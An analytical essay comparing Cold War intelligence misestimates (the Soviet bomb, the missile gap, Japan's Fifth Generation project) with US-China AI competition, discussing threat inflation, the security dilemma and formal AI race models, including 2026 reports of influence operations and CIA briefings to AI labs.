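The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces what the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had predicted:

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
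| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The estimates became more precise but less accurate. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb on 20 September, according to Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive. President Truman announced the test three days later.

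The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". This is fair if the error is measured from mid-1950, the earliest date in the agency's estimate. But the 1948 memo, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, called that date only "remotely possible". The error was almost four years if measured from the date the agency considered most probable.

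The analysts relied mainly on what they knew about uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain had taken control of supplies elsewhere, and they restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. The analysts assumed these controls were working and that the Soviet programme must therefore be slow.

In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only to make uranium metal, and shipping papers later showed it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have used up all the uranium the CIA thought it had within four years. Either the calcium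 evidence was misleading or the uranium estimate was too low. The analysts trusted the uranium estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

In fact, the Soviet Union had found large deposits in eastern Germany. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says about 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe by 1951, most of them in East Germany.

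Few people seem to have gained much from the low estimate, though it suited officials who wanted to believe that the uranium controls were working. Steury explains the estimate in more ordinary ways. The analysts were mostly scientists, who may have distrusted reports from spies, and they gave the subject little attention. Of about 80 estimates that the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

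After the test, some estimates were too high. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence said the Soviet Union could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. Burr writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs even at the end of 1951. The Air Force stood to gain if the threat looked larger. The loss of the American atomic monopoly was also one of the reasons for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending.

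### How much time the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. He gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and they copied the design for their first bomb. He also told them about a problem with plutonium that they could not have discovered themselves, because they had no samples to test. As late as July 1950, months after Fuchs's conviction, CIA analysts still did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from spying on the American project.

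Most estimates of the time the spies saved the Soviet Union are between one and two years. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave that range for Fuchs in November 1950, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In April 1951, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) credited Fuchs and three others with at least 18 months. One of the three, Bruno Pontecorvo, had defected in 1950, but the committee had no proof that he had spied before then. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov thought the spies had saved "one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017).

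Other estimates are a little wider. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, says the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that espionage saved roughly one and a half to three years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. It also describes a 1990s dispute over credit, in which former Soviet intelligence officers said their information had made the bomb possible and the scientists responded by publishing secret records of their own work.

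Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, a historian's blog post and replies to readers, doubts that anyone can put a reliable figure on the saving. Soviet scientists repeated the American work to check it, and most of the effort of making a bomb goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. A country needs both a design and the material:

date of the bomb = the later of (date the design is ready, date the material is ready)

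Suppose the Soviet Union would have had enough plutonium by August 1949 with or without spies. The stolen bomb design then saved 16 months if Soviet scientists would have needed until the end of 1950 to produce their own, but no time if they would have finished by early 1949. This example simplifies the history, because the spies also passed on some information about producing plutonium.

Captured material could save a country as much time as stolen secrets. In 1945, Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, said the find saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor.

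### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. That autumn it launched the first two satellites, Sputnik 1 and 2. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 ICBMs in service by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, compare later forecasts with the actual numbers of launchers:

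| Forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

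The "gap" was the difference between these forecasts and the number of missiles the United States planned to build. Early estimates gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried hard. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the new figures gave the number it probably would build. The new figures were more useful, but critics accused the administration of changing the method to make the threat look smaller.

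Analysts had good evidence that the missile worked, because they could monitor test flights, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was deploying. One clue was the pace of testing. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959 but counted only 25, and it concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme.

The lack of launch sites was a stronger clue. In the spring of 1960, an interagency group checked about 95 suspected locations, many of them from an Air Force list. It confirmed only one, the already known test range, and classed four others as possible. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them.

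The estimators decided that a lack of evidence of deployment did not mean that there was none, since American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. That was reasonable for a small force but much less so for a large one. If planes photograph a share *c* of the places where missiles might be, and the Soviet Union has *n* sites spread among those places at random, the chance of missing every site is

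P(none seen) = (1 − c)ⁿ.

If the planes had covered 15% of the likely places, they would have had a 52% chance of finding no sites if there were four, but only a 4% chance if there were 20. These numbers are illustrative, and a government could put its sites where planes had not flown. But finding nothing should have lowered the high estimates more than it did. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer to the truth on ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

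### Who gained from the missile estimates

Each American service tended to favour the number that suited it. A large Soviet force would justify expanding the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower figures. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the services' short-term interests. The Army and Navy had as much at stake as the Air Force, yet their figures were closest to the truth. An interested party's estimate therefore needs checking but is not necessarily wrong.

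The high figures also helped Democrats in the 1960 presidential race. That October, the party's candidate, John F. Kennedy, said the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. His claim was partly excusable, since the official estimates also put Soviet numbers far too high.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev replied that the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. American analysts accepted his claim of mass production as fact in two 1959 papers.

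### How satellites ended the missile gap

The first usable photographs from Corona, an American spy satellite programme, arrived in August 1960. A flight that December photographed a Soviet ICBM site for the first time. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. By September, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof came from a satellite flight in late 1961.

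Analysts then worked out why they had been so wrong. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, and crews could not keep its very cold fuel loaded for long. The Soviet Union had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. American analysts had seen the tests continue and assumed that mass deployment would follow.

The United States kept building missiles after the supposed gap disappeared. It had never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during that period, and by 1967 it had deployed more than 1,000. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary under Kennedy, said that year that the country would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The build-up also had other causes. The armed services had their own plans for missiles, and the Soviet Union did eventually build a large force, partly because of a security dilemma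 in which each side armed against the other.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then increasingly dense chips. The fifth was meant to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The government spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, through a new research institute called ICOT.

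ICOT's researchers planned to write knowledge as logical rules and have many processors apply them at once. For example, the computer would infer that Aiko is Chie's grandparent from "Aiko is Ben's parent", "Ben is Chie's parent" and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Computers of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second, and ICOT's target was 100 million to a billion.

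In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry and urged the United States to start its own national programme. The fear was plausible because Japanese companies had recently taken most of the world market for the newest memory chips, after an earlier research project backed by the same ministry. But the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the *New York Review of Books* that year that the book's promises for AI were greatly exaggerated.

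Several Western programmes followed. American computer and chip companies set up a joint research company, MCC, under Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. The US military's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on goals such as a self-driving military vehicle. Britain's Alvey Programme had a budget of £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million. Each programme also had domestic motives, but Japan's plan helped them win political support. Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest in the alarm, because he had helped found companies that sold the kind of AI the book recommended.

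By 1992, ICOT had built machines with up to 512 processors and reported speeds above 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of its target range. But it had not produced a computer that could converse or translate freely. Ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper, and few customers wanted a specialized machine that needed its own programming language. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. The work trained many researchers and advanced parallel computing, but it gave Japan no lead in AI.

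Secrecy had little to do with this mistake, because ICOT published its work and welcomed foreign visitors. Western experts knew its plans and could follow its progress, but in 1982 they could not know whether logical rules would lead to the promised abilities. The alarmists took an ambitious government plan as a forecast, and only the results could show that they were wrong.

### Threat inflation and its critics

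Scholars use the term threat inflation for presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the case for invading Iraq, suggests four signs of it:

- Claims go beyond anything that disinterested experts would find plausible.
- Officials choose the worst case on one question after another, even when the questions have little to do with each other.
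- They accept weak evidence of a threat but demand strong evidence against it.
- They argue in a circle, for instance by using a rival's supposed hostility as proof that it has the weapons.

By these standards, the main missile estimates were mostly honest mistakes. Independent experts had given similar numbers, and the agencies cut theirs sharply when better evidence arrived. The Air Force comes closer to threat inflation. It treated the failure to find launch sites as a failure of American spying, and it still forecast 550 launchers for mid-1963 while the other agencies were reducing their forecasts. Feigenbaum and McCorduck are harder to judge because they predicted research results, on which experts disagreed.

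One objection to the idea is that it relies on hindsight. People call an estimate inflated once they know it was too high, although it may have been reasonable at the time. Disinterested experts can also be hard to find, since those who know most about a weapon often work for its maker.

Randall Schweller argues in *Unanswered Threats* (2004) that states often do too little about real dangers, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. A scholar who studies only false alarms will miss such cases. Officials also underestimated the danger of the Soviet bomb.

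A third objection is that underestimating a danger can cost far more than overestimating it. If a threat has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and preparations costing *C* would prevent it, they are worth making when

p × L > C.

If a threat has a 10% chance of causing a loss 20 times the cost of preparing for it, the expected loss is twice that cost. This can justify preparing for an unlikely threat, but not telling the public that the threat is likely. The calculation leaves out the chance that preparing will alarm the rival and increase the danger.

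### Comparing missiles with AI models

Two mistakes from these cases could easily recur with AI. In the 1940s, analysts trusted controls on uranium and overlooked a new source of it. Officials who rely on chip controls today could similarly underestimate China if smuggled, rented or Chinese-made chips are more plentiful than they think. As the Fifth Generation project showed, a government's plan to lead the world in a technology is poor evidence that it will do so, and this applies to China's 2017 AI plan.

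Stolen secrets probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the bomb, but only because it had good physicists and could make its own plutonium. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the nuclear race with the AI race, where computing power is a major bottleneck. The comparison works fairly well for a stolen training method, which is of little use without chips, but less well for stolen model weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

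In some ways, China's AI is easier to judge than Soviet missiles were. Anyone can download and test the best Chinese open-weight models, so an error as large as the 1961 error about Soviet launchers is very unlikely for those models. They also already work, unlike the computers Japan promised in 1982. But the tests show only what a model can do on chosen tasks, and estimates of the Chinese lag range from one to eight months depending on the measure. Missiles were easier to measure in this respect, and that dispute could end, because launchers were large and fixed in place and every agency could agree on how to count them.

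Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show how capable the models inside are or whether their weights came from an American laboratory. The United States detected the first Soviet bomb from the radioactive dust it scattered across the Pacific, but a government could use a stolen model for years without producing any such sign. Outsiders would probably learn of the theft only from the thief's own network or from someone inside, as the CIA learned of Khrushchev's bluff from Penkovsky. Analysts in 1961 could check Penkovsky's story against satellite photographs, but they would have no such photographs to confirm an informant's story about stolen weights.

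## Whether warning of a threat speeds up an arms race

Warnings about a rival can add to the danger they describe. If American officials believe that China is about to overtake them, they may cut safety checks and tighten sanctions, and Chinese officials may hurry too. In formal models of technology races, much depends on how large the rivals think the gap is. Accusations against China have probably helped change some American policies, but there is little public evidence that they have made American AI companies work faster than profit and competition with one another already did.

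### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states have fewer harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and trade. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, overlooked this threat when he argued that a superior German fleet could open the way to conquering Britain, while a superior British fleet posed no such danger to Germany.

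Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive a rival's surprise move can wait, while one that could not must act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how vulnerable their country was. Opponents believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

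Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are, so a warning can worsen the security dilemma even when no weapon has changed. A warning can also narrow the choices that leaders consider. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would, and it recommended building.

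### When firmness works and when it backfires

Jervis also described two opposite ways in which states cause the conflict they want to avoid, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* outlines both. In the spiral model, one state punishes another, hoping it will behave better. The other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the first state punishes it harder. In the deterrence model, the first state makes the mistake of giving way. The other takes the concession as weakness, demands more and ignores later warnings that turn out to be serious.

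A warning about China is neither a punishment nor a concession, but it makes leaders readier to punish and less ready to concede. Whether that helps depends on the other state:

| Question about the other state | Firmness is safer if | Conciliation is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Does it want more than it admits? | It does, and knows it | It does not, or does not see itself as an aggressor |
| Are its demands legitimate? | They are not, and it knows this | They are, or it sincerely thinks so |
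| How strong is it? | It is strong, and will think it frightened the other side | It is weak |
| Would a concession help it take more later? | Yes | No |

For AI, the answers conflict. China is strong, and advanced chips would help it build better models, which could help it make further gains. Both facts favour firmness. But Beijing describes access to technology as part of its right to development and probably believes this, and its government is unlikely to be racing to build superintelligence, which are reasons for conciliation. The research offers no way to weigh these conditions against each other. Good Authority, a website on which political scientists explain their field, notes that the literature gives little guidance on when each model is likely to dominate.

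Better information can stop only some spirals. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes conflicts that grow out of the security dilemma, in which states know what they are doing, from other kinds with different causes and solutions. An accurate estimate of Chinese models could calm people who had overestimated them, but it would do less to calm two governments that understood each other and still felt unsafe.

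China and the United States would also find it hard to prove they meant no harm. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can safely reveal good intentions only when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Capable AI models do not meet the first condition, because people can use the same model to find software flaws and either fix or exploit them.

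### A race in which everyone knows the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the fear of losing. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

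A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams, which ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will hold back as long as

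(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

A lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by going from complete safety to none. If enmity is 0.8, a leading team that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of a disaster is 25%. If its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.125, and the chance rises to 87.5%.

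Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader knows its true lead. The same reasoning can show what happens if a leader gets it wrong while the second team knows the truth and responds in its own interest:

| True lead | What the leader believes | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Leader | 25% | 0.75 |
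| 0.6 | 0.1 (false alarm) | 0.125 | Leader | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | Leader | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 (complacency) | 0.75 | Second team | about 35% | about 0.13 |

After a false alarm, the leader gives up most of its precautions to win a race it would have won anyway. A complacent leader loses the race, as the deterrence model suggests. But by its own values it ends up no worse off than if it had known the truth, because winning would have required building something very likely to cause a disaster.

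That last result depends on enmity. If the leader considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, complacency reduces its payoff from 0.1 to 0. Even then, the false alarm does more harm, reducing its payoff from 0.6 to 0.1. People who think a Chinese victory would be catastrophic still have reason to want an accurate estimate of the gap.

The model leaves out a great deal. In it, safety only slows a team down, although real customers may prefer a reliable product. The teams choose a safety level once and can't make agreements, and the race is decided only once. If it weren't, a team that fell behind could try again with its next AI system, and a rival's small lead would be much less frightening.

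### When information lowers the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races by how much the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The risk is always lowest when they know neither. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of zero if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. But knowing both is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

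In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)],

where *k* is capability minus safety and *m* is how decisive the race is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, a 73% chance when *m* is 10 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50. Cutting corners is hardly worthwhile in the first case and very tempting in the last.

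When states' progress is public, those that are far apart can relax, but those that are close cut their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a lead strongly affects who wins. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state roughly a 65% chance of winning.

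These results carry over to AI only if there are two states whose capabilities stay fixed during the race, a disaster harms both equally, both know how decisive the race is, and neither can choose to reveal or hide its progress. The basic version also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter as well, both states took more risks, because each received less of the benefit of its own caution. Another model gives a different answer about the gap. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an early version of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

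Historical examples also offer only limited support. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American missile build-up, driven by a missile gap that did not exist, to show how a state takes risks when it wrongly thinks it is behind. They use the space race, in which the United States hurried after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, as an example of states that can see they are close. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it rather than test it.

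Warnings about China can affect two quantities in these models. A claim that China is close makes Americans think the gap is smaller. A claim that the winner will dominate the world raises enmity, which Emery-Xu and colleagues define partly by how much a state would lose if its rival won. Both changes lead to fewer precautions. A warning that gives an accurate and fairly large estimate of the gap could lead to more.

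### Race rhetoric and the cost of silence

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of an actual race and argued that talk of a race was also a hazard in itself. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and of a higher risk of conflict. The distinction matters because companies and governments might begin to race only after enough people had told them a race was under way.

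Chatham House (2023), a British foreign policy institute, adds that a government may skip ethical rules if an advantage seems urgent enough. A government may also keep the rules only as a way to get ahead, which would give it little reason to follow them when they slow it down.

One reply is that a real threat remains even if nobody mentions it. If Chinese hackers are trying to copy an American company's model weights, the company needs to know. Defenders also need to know how long they have to fix software flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. Silence can also let rumours spread. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' results, secrecy about capabilities is more dangerous than openness unless the race is very decisive.

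Experts also disagree about how much of the danger comes from racing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses whether the greatest risk is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI. If it is the uncertain period, much of the danger would remain even if the language were calmer.

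How people act on a warning probably matters more than whether they use the word "race". A warning about theft is unlikely to start a spiral if it leads to better security for model weights. Like Jervis's barred windows, that security threatens only those who are trying to steal. The same warning might start a spiral if it is used to justify broad sanctions. Export controls, for example, slow Chinese hospitals and carmakers as well as the Chinese army, so Beijing can reasonably regard them as an attempt to hold the whole country back.

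### Companies that cite China when they lobby

American technology companies have used the Chinese threat in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on a study its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it comes partly from a long-standing critic of race rhetoric. One of its examples is an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". Like the railway memo, the passage compares Chinese dominance with Western dominance and leaves out the possibility that neither side will dominate.

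Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the argument that regulation would let China win, but only if the American lead is small. A leader whose safety level is lower than its lead will win even if its rival drops every precaution. If American companies were ahead of China by 0.6, Congress could require a safety level of almost 0.6 from all of them without risking a loss to China. If they were ahead by 0.1, it could require very little. A legal minimum would also stop American companies from undercutting one another on safety. A lobbyist who exaggerates China's progress therefore makes safety rules look riskier than they are.

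People can cite the same threat to support different policies. David Sacks used it to argue for light regulation, and Anthropic used it to argue for chip controls, which the company had long supported. Neither case suggests that the threat changed anyone's mind. But lobbying that cites the threat could still speed up AI development, even if engineers weren't afraid of it, if it persuaded Congress to drop a rule that would have slowed every American company.

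### The covert campaign against data centres

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that people in China had secretly joined an American debate about AI. Its report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned. The people behind one group wrote English comments and made images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. They posed as Americans and posted the material on X, often beside links to genuine news stories. In one case, they asked ChatGPT for a comic strip about prices at a power grid operator's auctions, based on real reporting by a regional newspaper.

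OpenAI thinks the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese and uploaded reports on their own work. This is fairly good evidence of who they were, but it does not show that anyone in Beijing had ordered a campaign against American data centres. The same accounts tried to produce insults against Chinese dissidents abroad, a more familiar task for such contractors.

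The second group made cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Some of the terms it used suggested links to China's police, although OpenAI could not establish where the users worked. OpenAI connected this group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

Most posts in the two campaigns got little or no response. OpenAI placed both campaigns in the lowest category of a standard scale for influence operations, meaning that they stayed on one platform and did not spread. It still considers them significant because they show operators trying out arguments against what it calls a foundation of American technological leadership.

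OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, so it has an interest in how Americans see opponents of data centres. Its report still calls the debate legitimate and says the operators exploited existing concerns. An advocate of data centres could misuse the finding by treating opposition to them as Chinese propaganda, but nothing in the report supports that. The operators copied a complaint about electricity prices that Americans were already making, and their copying it doesn't affect whether it is right.

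### CIA briefings for American laboratories

The CIA has begun giving leading American AI companies top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI, the Washington Post reported on 8 December 2026. The aim is to help American firms "maintain their lead over China", according to the Post report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). One current and two former officials confirmed the programme, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026). A former official said the agency had created a new unit to run it.

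Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, reports that the briefings cover where China is making progress, where it is struggling and which American technologies its spies want. Officials listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as recipients, but the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The companies declined to comment or did not respond. Stan also notes that the Post disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI.

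American agencies have long briefed companies on threats to those companies' secrets, and during the Cold War the CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to defence contractors. But it avoided stealing foreign companies' secrets to help particular American companies. President Obama banned such collection in 2014, and President Biden called it illegitimate in a 2022 order. The CIA declined to tell the Post how the briefings fit with that order. The order might allow a general account of Chinese strategy, but probably not details of one Chinese company's training methods.

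The parts of the briefings probably have different effects, because telling a company which of its secrets Chinese spies want helps it protect them, while telling it where Chinese developers are stuck could help it compete. In the race models, accurate news that China is struggling would allow American companies to be more careful. But the CIA's stated aim is to preserve a lead, and companies might use the information to extend that lead.

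China's foreign ministry responded the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China was "gravely concerned" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026*, 2026). She accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing other countries' trade secrets. She said that China would protect its right to development, but announced no countermeasure.

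This exchange resembles the start of a spiral. TechSpot reports that pressure to change the CIA's policy grew as American officials accused China of taking technology on a large scale. Those accusations likely contributed to the briefings, and Beijing now accuses the United States of much the same thing. Each government presents its own conduct as a response to the other's, which the MIT notes list among the causes of spirals. But one complaint at a press conference does not show that an arms race is under way. A new Chinese programme that officials created because of the briefings would be stronger evidence.

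### How to tell whether a warning caused the acceleration

American AI companies had many reasons to hurry even without competition from China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team reacts to its closest rival, and by most measures in 2026 that rival was American.

The model can be adapted to rivals with different levels of enmity. The leader then has to keep its safety level no higher than the lowest value of Δ/*e* among them. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, which limits safety to 0.5. A Chinese rival is 0.6 behind with an enmity of 0.9, which would limit it to 0.67. The leader chooses the lower limit, 0.5. If a warning then convinces the leader that the Chinese gap is only 0.3, the Chinese limit falls to 0.33, and the leader gives up a third of its remaining precautions.

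Leaving out the American rival would double the warning's apparent effect, making it look as if safety had fallen from 0.67 to 0.33. If the warning had put the gap at 0.5, it would have had no effect, because the American rival would still have set the limit.

To measure the effect of a warning, researchers could compare how long companies test models before release for products that face a strong Chinese competitor and for products that don't. Suppose that after a prominent warning, average testing time falls from 60 days to 40 for the first group and from 60 to 45 for the second. The warning might then explain five of the 20 days cut from the first group's testing, and the other 15 would have been cut anyway. Even this estimate would be uncertain, since a new Chinese model often causes both the warning and the extra competition.

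An experiment could isolate the effect of the wording. Researchers could give officials identical facts about Chinese AI, describe the situation to half of them as a race and to the other half as ordinary competition, and ask how much safety testing each official would require. A difference between the two groups' answers would show that the wording affects judgement, but not that any company had released a model sooner.

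Internal records would be more direct evidence. A memo showing that a company's managers skipped a safety test because of a Chinese release would be far more convincing than a statement to Congress, where citing China helps to win an argument. Government action that went beyond what companies would do for profit, such as a state-funded crash programme to build AGI, would also be informative. The Chinese equivalent would be an order that cited American warnings or sanctions as a reason to speed up AI development.

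Participants sometimes say what they would have done without the warning. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. This is good evidence that he acted out of fear of Germany. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an account by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If so, the project continued without the threat that had helped to start it.
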